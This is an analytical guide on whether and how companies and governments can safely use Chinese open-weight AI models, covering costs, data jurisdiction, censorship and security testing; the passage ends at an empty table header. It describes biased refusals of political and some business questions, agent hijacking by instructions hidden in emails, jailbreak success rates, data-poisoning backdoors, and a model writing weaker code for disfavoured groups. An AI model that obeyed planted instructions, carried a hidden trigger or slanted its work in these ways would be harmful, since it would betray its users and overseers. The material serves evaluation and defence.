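A newer, smaller model can also be more capable than an older, larger one. 金融界 reports that in DeepSeek's own tests, the July update of V4 Flash scored 25.2 on a difficult agent benchmark, while the preview version of the much larger V4 Pro scored 15.8. Before renting servers, a company should check that the weights it can download are for the same version as the published score.

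The licence can add a cost that no price list shows. DeepSeek released V4 Pro and V4 Flash under the MIT licence, which lets anyone run, change and sell the models for free as long as they keep the copyright notice. Some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, and a big company should do this before it calculates its savings. Every $10,000 a month in licence fees would raise the break-even volume for hosting K3.1 Pro by 12,500 agent jobs a month. A small company is unlikely to reach the limits in such licences, but it is also unlikely to have 60 agent jobs an hour.

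## How to find out where the data goes and whose law applies

Suppose a company wants an AI model to summarise a confidential contract that contains a customer's name, prices and product plans. Running the model on private servers rarely saves money, so the company will probably do so only if the cheaper options expose the contract too much.

On every route, the request contains the full text of the contract, the question and any earlier messages in the conversation. Encryption normally stops outsiders from reading the request in transit. But the model needs readable text, so the service decrypts the request on arrival, and whoever operates the machine could copy it. The legal position therefore depends mostly on who operates the machine and which governments can give that operator orders.

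| Route | Who receives the contract | Whose authorities could demand it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's or Moonshot's own service | The developer, in China | China's |
| American host | The host, at home or in a foreign data centre | The United States' and those of the data centre's country |
| European host without American ties | The host | Those of the host's country |
| The company's own hardware | Nobody outside the company | Those of the company's own country |

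### What Chinese developers keep

According to their privacy policies, DeepSeek (2026) and Moonshot AI (*Kimi Privacy Policy*, 2026) store personal data in China. Under Z.ai's *Privacy Policy* (2025), however, a company registered in Singapore provides the service and generally processes the data there.

| | DeepSeek | Moonshot (Kimi) | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of data | China | Mainland China | Generally Singapore |
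| How long it keeps chats | At least as long as the account exists | As long as the service needs them | As long as the account exists |
| Content sent through the API | Terms reportedly don't mention training | No training on it | No storage of it |
| Demands from authorities | May share data if it believes this is necessary | Needs no consent for national security or government instructions | Tells API customers, unless the law forbids it |

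What happens to the contract also depends on the type of account. If an employee pastes it into the ordinary Kimi chat, Moonshot may use it for training after removing details that identify people, but the prices and product plans could still end up in the training data. According to Kimi's help page *Data Usage and Sharing*, a user can opt out by writing to customer support, which may take 30 days to act once it has verified the user's identity. The opt-out covers the whole account, and Moonshot then leaves old and new conversations out of its training data, though models it has already trained would not change.

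Moonshot promises not to train on data from its business plan or its API. But Kimi's *Data processing & security* says only that API data is not persistently stored "for training purposes", which leaves open how long Moonshot keeps requests for other reasons, such as security. Caching also stores data, and DeepSeek keeps part of its cache on disk.

DeepSeek trains on what people type into its chat service, although users can switch this off. It is less clear whether it trains on API data. In *Does DeepSeek Train on API Data?*, the blogger cncsmonster compared the API terms with those for the app and website, and found a statement about training only in the app and website terms. That omission doesn't rule out training on API data, so a business customer should ask for a written promise that its data won't be used.

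Foreign users also need to check which Kimi site they are on. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Terms of Services* (2026), in force since 12 November, apply only to users in mainland China and direct everyone else to kimi.ai. But according to the help page on that overseas site, its data is also stored in mainland China, so the web address doesn't show where the servers are.

### What Chinese law requires

Critics of these services usually cite Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law. It requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to request this help. Article 8 requires the agencies to respect human rights and lawful interests, but the law does not require them to get a court order first or set out a court procedure for contesting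 a request.

Under Article 35 of the Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, police and state security agencies that need data for national security or a criminal investigation must follow strict approval procedures, and whoever holds the data must cooperate. Article 36 forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official permission. If the contract leaked and the company sued abroad, Moonshot would need that permission before handing its records to the court.

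The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, resembles European privacy law. Companies need consent or another listed legal ground to process personal information, and people can ask to see, correct or delete it. State agencies must stay within their legal powers. But a company can process personal information without consent to meet a legal duty, and Moonshot AI lists national security, criminal investigation and "instructions from government authorities" as examples. The law covers only information about people, so it would protect details about the customer's contact person but not the prices.

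Lawyers disagree about how much Article 7 matters. In a 2018 filing with the US telecoms regulator, Chinese lawyers for Huawei argued that Chinese law does not let the government force telecoms equipment makers to plant backdoors. Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, replied that what the law permits matters little, because it does little to restrain the Chinese state in practice. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School thinks Article 7 is vague and its importance overrated, since Beijing has other ways to pressure companies.

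All three could be right about the part they address. For a foreign customer the practical result is the same, because a developer in China cannot credibly promise to refuse its government's demands for data. Storing data in Singapore adds a second legal system, but it may not prevent Chinese government access. Z.ai reserves the right to transfer data to affiliates in other countries, and the Chinese authorities could pressure its parent company in Beijing.

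### Evidence of access and leaks

The Chinese government can demand data, but that doesn't show that it has. In June 2025 a senior US State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek was sharing user information with Beijing's surveillance apparatus, but published no evidence. TikTok, which has a Chinese parent company, says it has never received a request from the Chinese authorities for European users' data. Neither statement is strong evidence, because the United States is a rival of China and a company that had received an intelligence request would have to keep it secret.

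Fortune (2025) reported that researchers had found heavily disguised code in DeepSeek's web login page that could send some login information to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms operator that the United States has barred. The code was part of account creation and login. Finding such code is weaker evidence than recording a transfer, and the finding concerns login details rather than documents.

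The most detailed public allegation about where users' requests go comes from Anthropic, an American company. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, accuses seven Chinese developers of passing their customers' requests to Anthropic's model, Claude, to collect its answers. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, totals the alleged exchanges at about 190 million, including 23 million by Moonshot and 12.1 million by DeepSeek. During one ten-day period, Moonshot allegedly sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, an average of only five or six per account per day, which would look much like ordinary use.

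According to Anthropic, Moonshot silently forwarded the requests. ynet's *סערה בסין* (2026) reports that some contained information linked to military sites. If the allegation is true, a Kimi user's confidential document could have reached a company in China and then, without the user's knowledge, one in the United States. Anthropic competes with the developers it accuses, but The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reports that China's internet regulator took the matter seriously enough to investigate DeepSeek and Moonshot.

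The regulator had summoned all seven developers but soon focused on these two because of examples in Anthropic's report. By 22 September it had not decided on a penalty. As Stan points out, it can order a product off the market without going to court, which supports Clarke's and Daum's view that Beijing has leverage without Article 7. The case also shows the limits of privacy policies as evidence. Moonshot's current policy promises not to send personal information out of China without separate consent, but it took effect on 4 August, after the alleged forwarding from May to July.

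Ordinary security failures can expose a document without any government's involvement. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open. It held more than a million lines of records, including chat histories and secret keys that give software access to the service. The following month another security company, NowSecure, reported that DeepSeek's iPhone app sent some registration and device data unencrypted. American services have leaked data too. In March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations.

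### What regulators have decided

*DeepSeek and the China data question*, an analysis by Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, reports that DeepSeek's app drew investigations in 13 European jurisdictions within a year. The table shows the main DeepSeek cases and one TikTok case that bears on the same question.

| Regulator | Date | Action and legal ground | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 30 January 2025 | Ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data after it claimed that EU law did not apply to it | In force a year later |
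| South Korea | February to April 2025 | Found that DeepSeek had sent personal data abroad without users' consent | Service resumed after about ten weeks, with changes |
| Ireland | May 2025 | Fined TikTok €530 million and ordered it to stop transfers to China that lacked adequate protection | Regulator reconsidering the order in June 2026 |
| Berlin | June 2025 | Reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content, citing unlawful transfers to China | Both companies declined to remove it |
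| China | September 2026 | Investigated whether DeepSeek's and Moonshot's user data had reached Anthropic | Open on 22 September |

South Korea won the most concessions from DeepSeek. Its regulator found that the text users typed had gone to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company in the same group as TikTok. DeepSeek suspended its service, blocked those transfers and let users opt out of having their data used for training. Christakis attributes this cooperation to the regulator's record, which includes ordering companies to destroy AI models trained on unlawful data. In Europe, DeepSeek appointed a legal representative only in late May 2025, after Greek enforcement action, and it has continued to store Europeans' data in China.

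Berlin's case rests on a disputed reading of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Chapter V of the GDPR restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the EU. Guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, set three conditions for a transfer:

1. The sender is an organisation that the GDPR covers for this processing.
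2. It passes the data, or gives access to it, to another organisation.
3. The recipient is in a country outside the EU.

Christakis argues that people who type into DeepSeek's app send their own data straight to China, so no organisation in the EU exports it and Chapter V of the GDPR doesn't apply. The guidelines contain a very similar example with the same outcome. If this argument is right, Berlin chose the wrong legal ground, but DeepSeek would still have to follow the rest of the GDPR, including its rules on security, transparency and the legal basis for using data.

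That argument doesn't help the company with the contract. If the company sends its customer's personal details to DeepSeek, all three conditions are met: the GDPR covers the company, DeepSeek is another organisation, and the data goes to China. The EU has not recognised China's data protection as adequate, so the company would need another safeguard, usually standard contract terms, and would have to assess whether Chinese law undermines it. A service with servers elsewhere could require the same assessment. In the TikTok case, the Irish regulator objected to staff in China remotely accessing European data stored outside China. For Z.ai's customers, it therefore matters who can log in to the Singapore servers.

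Two of these legal questions were still being worked out in 2026. In June, the Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* reported that a court ruling had led the Irish regulator to reconsider its order. In September, the European Data Protection Board's *EDPB harmonises fining methodology and adopts final DSA-GDPR guidelines* announced final guidance on how the GDPR works with the Digital Services Act, the law under which Berlin had reported the app to Apple and Google.

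### The contract on an American or European host

With a third-party host, the contract goes to the host's machines and the developer normally never sees it. Databricks, an American data company, offers Moonshot's models as part of its own service and on its own terms, for example. Chinese authorities would have no direct claim on that data. But the host can read the contract, and its terms decide how long the text stays in its records. Before sending anything confidential, a customer should get written answers to these questions:

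- Which company operates the machines, and who owns it? The hosts available through OpenRouter can include the developer's own service in China, but customers can exclude those they don't want.
- Which logs contain the text of requests, how long does the host keep them, and which of its staff can read them? "Zero retention" offers may have exceptions for abuse checks and caching.
- Does the host use requests for training, or pass them to subcontractors?
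- Will it tell the customer about a legal demand before it complies?

Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, an American cloud company that receives a valid order must hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if the data is in another country. A US warrant can therefore reach a contract stored on an American company's server in Frankfurt. A European-owned host gives more protection, though American courts can also claim authority over foreign companies that do enough business in the United States.

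Under the CLOUD Act, American police still generally need a judge's warrant, based on evidence of a crime, to get the content of stored files, including files held abroad. The provider can challenge the warrant in court, which is the most important difference from China's National Intelligence Law. But a judge can forbid the provider to tell the customer about the warrant. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a separate law for intelligence work, has let US agencies collect foreigners' communications from American providers without individual warrants.

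European customers can't get a guarantee against such orders. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that the company couldn't promise never to hand French citizens' data to the US government without French approval. He added that this had never happened.

Courts can also make a provider keep data it had promised to delete, so a host that never stores requests is safer than one that promises to delete them after 30 days. In May 2025 an American judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including deleted ones, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times. The order also covered most API customers, but not those whose agreements barred OpenAI from storing their requests. The requirement to keep new conversations ended that September.

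### The contract on the company's own servers

If a company runs a downloaded model on its own server, its data does not go to China. A weights file cannot open a network connection by itself. The company downloads it once and a program on the server loads it, so the contract travels only from an employee's computer to that server. The developer receives no data that Chinese authorities could demand. Supporters of open weights say that this removes the data problem altogether. Christakis agrees that self-hosting resolves the question of data flows to China, but says it does not fix the flaws in the model itself.

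However, the program that loads the weights can open network connections. Christakis cites a warning from the security company HiddenLayer that the official DeepSeek-R1 files require a setting that lets code from the download run on the server. Protect AI, another security firm, found no vulnerabilities in the official R1 weights but found altered versions, uploaded by others, that could run any code when loaded. Such code could send the contract anywhere. Ordinary software may also send data to its developers. By default, vLLM, a free program for running models, sends usage statistics about the hardware and the model, but not the text of requests.

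Data leaks more commonly through tools. If the model searches the web for a product named in the contract, the search company sees the name and perhaps the surrounding sentence. A model that can send email or call other online services could pass on whole passages, by mistake or because it followed instructions on a malicious web page. The company can prevent most of this by blocking all outgoing connections from the server except the ones it needs. It should also check its own logs, because a private server that records every request builds up a searchable archive of confidential documents, which domestic courts can demand and a burglar or dishonest employee can copy.

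Which law applies also depends on who owns the hardware. Many self-hosters rent their servers, and an American hosting company is subject to the CLOUD Act even if the customer installed the model. Encrypting the disks with keys that the company doesn't have makes it much harder for the company to hand over readable files. Disk encryption gives less protection while the model is running, because the text is then unencrypted in the server's memory unless the hardware has special protection.

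None of these precautions help if staff send the contract to a product without knowing which model it uses or who runs it. Cursor's users did not know about its Moonshot base model, and users of other products could be just as unaware that their data goes to China. Under DeepSeek's policy, developers who use its API in their apps are responsible for telling their own users what happens to their data, so an employee could use DeepSeek through a writing assistant without ever seeing its name. Companies subject to the GDPR can ask a supplier for its list of subcontractors as well as the model's name, because a supplier that processes personal data for them needs their permission to use subcontractors. The list should show which company runs the model.

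### Open weights as protection from American control

Governments outside the United States and China also rely on a foreign power when they send data to an American service. Their concerns include the CLOUD Act and sudden loss of access. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they are based.

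No one can withdraw weights that have already been downloaded. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) treats this as a danger because a developer cannot recall a model that turns out to be harmful. A government that fears losing access can see it as an advantage, because it can keep a copy, run it in its own country under its own law, and adapt it to local languages without asking anyone.

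Some governments have acted on this reasoning and chosen Chinese models that they can use without sending their citizens' data to China. In January 2025, as European regulators were opening their investigations, India's technology minister announced that India would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers to address privacy concerns. In November 2025, Singapore's national AI programme chose Alibaba's Qwen as the base for a new version of its model for Southeast Asian languages, after using American models for earlier versions.

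Much of DeepSeek's popularity abroad, which is often cited as support for this argument, comes from its app. Christakis reports that downloads grew by 960% while regulators were taking action, and that the app had large market shares in countries under Western sanctions, such as Russia and Cuba. People there get a capable model that American companies might not offer them, but their data goes to China, so their countries have replaced one foreign dependence with another.

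The argument also supports open-weight models in general, not Chinese ones in particular. A European government could run Mistral Large 4 or the fully open Swiss model and rely on neither China nor the US for the model, though the results might be weaker. It would still need chips, and the best chips are American and subject to US export rules. The protection also covers only the version the government has already downloaded, so it would have to look for another supplier if new Chinese releases stopped.

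## How to test the model itself for security flaws and political bias

Running a downloaded model on a well-secured server keeps a company's documents away from the developer, but it doesn't remove any security flaws or political bias the model acquired in training. The model may slant its answers on Chinese politics, follow instructions an attacker has hidden in an email, or write insecure code. The company can test for each of these problems before using the model. A backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger, is much harder to find.

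### Political answers in Chinese and English

Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and have banned content that incites subversion or separatism. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) compares how four Chinese and five foreign models answer 145 questions about Chinese politics, including protests, dissidents and Taiwan. Pan and Xu asked each question 100 times and counted refusals and answers that missed the key facts completely.

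DeepSeek refused about 36% of Chinese prompts, while OpenAI's GPT-4o refused none. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology.

Censored training text could explain some of this, because Chinese websites contain little about banned subjects. But the Chinese models refused far less often on 30 less sensitive topics. The gap in refusal rates between Chinese and English prompts was also much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. Pan and Xu therefore suspect deliberate compliance with the rules, though they say their data cannot prove it. Ordinary users can run into the same restrictions, as when DeepSeek refused to give the researchers travel advice about one section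 of the Great Wall, possibly because inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

Counting refusals misses models that answer with propaganda. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, paired each question about China with a similar one about another country. For example, he matched the Tiananmen Square killings with those at Kent State University, where American troops shot student protesters in 1970. An AI judge then rated each answer from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure party talking points). Small models from Alibaba's Qwen family gave these results on 16 questions in Chinese:

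| Model | Release | Refused | Average slant of the other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 6% | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 25% | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0% | 5.00 |

All three scored about 1 on the matching questions about other countries. A test that counted only refusals would have ranked the most slanted model first.

The AI judge probably exaggerates the slant. In a related check of 96 answers, it flagged 43 as evasive in the party's favour, and a human rater agreed on only 14. Human reviewers still found large differences between models. They classed 94% of Qwen2.5's Chinese answers as propaganda, but only 9% of those from Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and none from Z.ai's GLM-4. GLM-4 is also a Chinese model, so origin alone doesn't predict how a model will answer.

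Small tests can also mislead. In a test with eight pairs of questions, Moonshot's Kimi K2 seemed to censor questions about China 88 percentage points more often than the matching questions, but the difference fell to nine points with 32 pairs. In the larger test, the leading American models treated both kinds of question about equally, though Amazon's Nova censored the China questions 38 points more often.

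A model's answers can also vary with the language of the question. CAISI measures the average share of Communist Party talking points that a model's answers agree with. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the share was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and minimal in Spanish and Arabic. China Media Project (2025) describes SpeechMap, a project that put 50 questions on topics sensitive in China to Chinese models in English, Chinese and Finnish, with Finnish as a control.

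Models can refuse to answer even when asked in English. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 refused 85% of English requests about China and 11% of those about foreign subjects. DeepSeek refused 90% and 11%, respectively. These rates are much higher than the other tests suggest, but the figures aren't comparable because the requests, model versions and scoring differ. A company should write its own questions in every language its customers use, and check the content of the answers as well as the refusals.

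### Filters on the service and bias in the weights

Some of the censorship comes from filters that developers add to their own services. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how filters in DeepSeek's official app interrupt or overwrite answers on sensitive subjects. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that DeepSeek's API can also return the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer.

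Such filters can affect ordinary business questions. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* found that on Moonshot's own service, Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions, including some about Nintendo and Ralph Lauren. It answered all 20 when the same requests went through another provider. Refusals were otherwise rare, with 18 in 23,736 attempts by eight Chinese providers' models.

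The weights also contain political bias. CAISI and the security company CrowdStrike both found it when they ran DeepSeek's weights outside DeepSeek's own service. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified an internal pattern linked to Chinese government positions in versions of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. Fine-tuned and distilled models may inherit the bias. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which R1's censorship persisted across languages and passed to models distilled from it.

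The strength of the bias differs even between one company's models. *R1dacted* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3 on 10,030 prompts chosen because R1 had censored them, and V3 censored only about 13%. Choosing the prompts this way makes V3 look less biased relative to R1.

*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared DeepSeek-R1's answers to 100 China-sensitive questions with those of mostly Western models. DeepSeek-R1 differed significantly from them, but the version hosted by Amazon did not. This result is hard to reconcile with bias in the weights. A host may add its own instructions or alter the model, which could explain the difference. Testing DeepSeek-R1 on one service therefore doesn't establish how it behaves on another.

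People who have the weights can also try to remove the bias. Independent groups have published versions of R1 that answer political questions without refusing and keep most of the original's benchmark performance. The edits can damage a model's knowledge, though. When Frank edited four small models, three answered accurately, but Qwen3-8B substituted false information in 72% of its answers. Anyone who uses an "uncensored" version should check its facts again.

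### CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, published on 30 September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, the updated R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights locally, so filters on DeepSeek's own service did not affect the results.

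One group of tests measured agent hijacking. For example, an AI agent sorting a user's email might read a message from an attacker containing instructions to forward the user's passwords. The agent fails the test if it follows them. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents based on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents based on the American frontier models.

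Other tests combined openly malicious requests with a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing a request to get past a model's refusals. For the political test, CAISI asked 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. The number of questions and the phishing result in the table come from *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, an article in the trade publication Daily Security Review. Ticong gives the figures for login codes and political narratives.

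| Test | DeepSeek model | Result | American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to steal two-factor login codes when attacked | R1 | 37% | 4% |
| Wrote phishing emails when attacked | V3.1 | 48% | 0% (leading model) |
| Answered openly malicious requests with a jailbreak | R1-0528 | 94% | 8% |
| Repeated misleading party narratives in English | V3.1 | 5% | 2–3% |
| Repeated misleading party narratives in Chinese | V3.1 | 12% | 2–3% |

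The announcement has a clear political slant. It quotes the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, saying "American AI dominates". Its claim that DeepSeek models repeated four times as many party narratives is consistent with the figures for answers in Chinese, but it leaves out that V3.1 avoided such narratives in 88% of those answers.

The differences in hijacking and jailbreaking are too large to dismiss as a matter of how the results were presented. But they apply to only three models from 2025 and don't show that Chinese models in general are easy to hijack.

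### Safeguards in the models of 2026

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking much better. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), evaluators ran the weights on their own servers and placed the model in a simulated office with emails, calendar entries and documents. They hid instructions for four malicious tasks in each kind of material. From 31 publicly known attacks, they chose the ones that worked best against each model, and none of these hijacked GLM-5.2.

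CAISI then used an automated system to develop new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American ones. This test covered only one malicious task and one place to hide the attack, so the ranking is less certain than the result for known attacks.

American models have also failed against new attacks. CAISI found that an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted older attacks much better than its predecessor had, but was far more vulnerable to attacks developed specifically for it. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. They succeeded at least once against every model, although some models were much harder to hijack than others. Attacks that worked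 on the stronger models often worked on the weaker ones, but the reverse was rarely true.

GLM-5.2 refused harmful requests less consistently. CAISI gave it 30 requests for help with hacking that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when the evaluators used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when given ten tasks that asked it to build working attacks on software without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models, and in more detail, though fewer than the other Chinese models in the test.

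SaferAI, a nonprofit, found even weaker safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. SaferAI's results probably differ from CAISI's because the two groups worded their tasks differently. GLM-5.2 also refused nothing in CAISI's tests when the tasks didn't mention a malicious purpose.

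CAISI tested the American models with the extra filters their customers get, and GLM-5.2 without any, as a self-hoster would run it. The results therefore compare the models as people would use them and don't show which developer did better at training its model to refuse. A self-hoster can add a separate filter, such as Shieldstral, a small open-weight model from Mistral that checks text and images against written rules.

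Filters and refusals protect a company from misuse by its own customers or staff, but they do little to protect the public from someone who has downloaded the weights, because that person can leave out the filter and remove the refusals. CAISI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on the risk of misuse. Closed models have weaknesses too. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked widely on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but xAI and Google can fix their models for every customer at once.

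While developing Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI noticed that the model kept getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws with further training. For the open-weight release, the company tried to limit this ability by removing security-related data from two stages of training, while keeping ordinary programming tasks. It then measured the effect using recently disclosed flaws in software such as Linux. The released version solved 81.0% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that data.

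The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still completes four out of five tasks and does much better than Kimi K3. The benchmark is Moonshot's own, so outsiders can't check the figures, but the comparison is useful because it tests the same model with and without the data. It suggests that a model can learn a lot about hacking from general programming data, which a developer can't remove without making the model worse at programming.

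### Politically sensitive words and insecure code

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) looked for political bias in the code that DeepSeek-R1 writes. Researchers gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied only the description of the customer, which had nothing to do with the task. In one version, for instance, the code was for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. With 121 descriptions and five attempts at each combination of task and description, they collected 30,250 answers from each model they tested.

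R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of its answers when the prompt didn't describe the customer. Lawfare reports 16% for a Western open-weight model, so R1 was competitive on ordinary requests. R1's rate rose to 27.2% when the customer was an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this 43% relative increase as "almost 50%". Mentioning Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

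R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while the Western models almost always complied. Its written reasoning sometimes contained a complete plan for the task, followed by a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike ran the weights directly, so a filter on DeepSeek's service could not have caused the refusals.

In a larger test, the researchers asked R1 to build a website for a Uyghur community. The site had a working sign-up page and an administration panel, but anyone could open the panel without logging in. Each time the researchers repeated the request, the result had severe flaws. A website for a football fan club also had flaws, but they were much less serious.

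CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not train the model to write bad code for these groups. It suggests that training on the party's values led R1 to associate the groups' names with something negative, and that this affected unrelated work. Researchers have seen similar side effects elsewhere and call them emergent misalignment. The explanation is plausible, but CrowdStrike did not test it.

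The Tibet result alone is weaker than it looks. Each description produced 250 answers, so the eight-point rise has a margin of error of about seven points. The test also compared 120 descriptions with the baseline, and about six would differ significantly by chance alone. The overall evidence is stronger because the harmful words had a common theme and a smaller model distilled from R1 showed the same pattern. However, the smaller model is not an independent replication, since it learned from R1's answers and the same company tested it. An AI judge also scored the code, although it identified vulnerable code correctly in 91% of the 85 answers that a human checked.

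These results apply to a model from January 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. A company can cheaply repeat the test on its own programming tasks by changing only the customer's name, location or politics and comparing the number of security flaws in the code. Whatever the result, the company should leave those details out of programming requests if possible, because the model doesn't need them.

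### Why a clean test can't rule out a backdoor

A backdoor would resemble the CrowdStrike result, except that someone would have put it there on purpose. For example, the model might write secure code unless its input included a particular company's name. The developer could add a backdoor, but so could an outsider who plants text where developers collect training data.

An outsider may need little text to compromise a model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic, AISI and other institutions, describes training models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included poisoned documents. About 250 of these documents compromised the largest models as well as the smallest, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. At 1,000 tokens each, these documents would make up about a millionth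 of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens.

The largest model in that experiment is far smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and nobody knows whether 250 documents would be enough at that size. But a developer that wanted to put a backdoor in its own model could use as many documents as it liked.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports that the success of attacks during fine-tuning also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not on their share of the data. A company that buys training data to customise a model therefore can't assume that adding its own clean data will offset any poisoned examples in what it bought.

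Testers who find no failures in n attempts can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about

3/n

With 30,000 clean answers, the limit is one in 10,000. But that limit only applies to requests like the ones in the test, and an attacker would choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to try. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^20 possible four-token triggers. At a million tests per second, trying them all would take about three million years.

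Open weights make it possible to look inside the model, which may work better than guessing triggers. The crosscoder method used in the research mentioned above compares the internal patterns of two models and can find differences that nobody specified in advance, including the pattern linked to Chinese government positions. But the same comparison could easily miss a backdoor, because a backdoor may stay inactive until its trigger appears, while a pattern like the political one is active on many ordinary political questions.

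Detectors that use a model's internal activity can also seem more accurate than they are. Frank trained a simple one to tell politically sensitive prompts from neutral ones, and it classified every training example correctly. It was just as accurate after he shuffled the labels at random, because it had thousands of internal values to fit only 48 examples. A detector's accuracy is meaningful only when it is measured on examples it wasn't trained on.

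CrowdStrike's result is the closest thing to a backdoor in the tests of Chinese models described here, but CrowdStrike considers it an accident. CAISI's tests of hijacking, refusals and political answers would probably not reveal a backdoor with an unknown trigger, so they are no evidence that the models are free of one.

The same limits apply to models from every country, and no test could prove an American model free of backdoors either. American and European developers also train on text from the internet, where an outsider could plant poisoned documents, and customers of a closed model can't examine its weights at all. Judging by motives, a buyer may still reasonably think a deliberate backdoor is more likely in a model from a rival country, whose government can put pressure on the developer.

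### Limits on what the model may do

An attacker can usually try more than once. CAISI's attempts to make R1 steal login codes succeeded 37% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. At the American models' 4% rate, the chance would still be about a third. The American models are clearly preferable on this measure, but neither they nor R1 should have access to login codes they don't need.

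Software outside the model has to enforce these limits, because a hijacked model may ignore an instruction to be careful. For common jobs, reasonable limits might be:

| Job | What the model may do by itself | What needs approval or an outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising email | Read one mailbox and write summaries | Sending or forwarding messages, running attachments |
| Answering customers | Look up the orders of the customer it is talking to | Refunds, account changes |
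| Programming | Edit a copy of the code and run tests on an isolated machine | Adding the code to the product, any access to live systems or passwords |
| Research on Chinese politics or history | Find and translate documents | Factual claims, which staff compare with other sources |

The person approving an action should see exactly what the model will do, including the full email address or command, because a hijacked model could describe it misleadingly. Code needs the same security scan and human review whichever model wrote it. These checks also limit the damage from an unknown backdoor because they don't depend on recognising its trigger.

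Self-hosters should record a digital fingerprint of the files they tested and check that the files match it before each installation. They need to repeat the security, political bias and ability tests after any fine-tuning or change to the model's standing instructions or tools.

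## How governments decide which uses to allow

A company can limit what a Chinese model may do because it knows its software, staff and documents, but a government has to write one rule for thousands of organisations, many of which don't know which models their suppliers use. The rule can cover the developer's app, the developer's hosted service or every use of the weights, even on a machine with no connection to China. The table lists the main options from narrowest to widest, followed by support for domestic models.

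| Measure | What it covers | Who has adopted or proposed it | Risk it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
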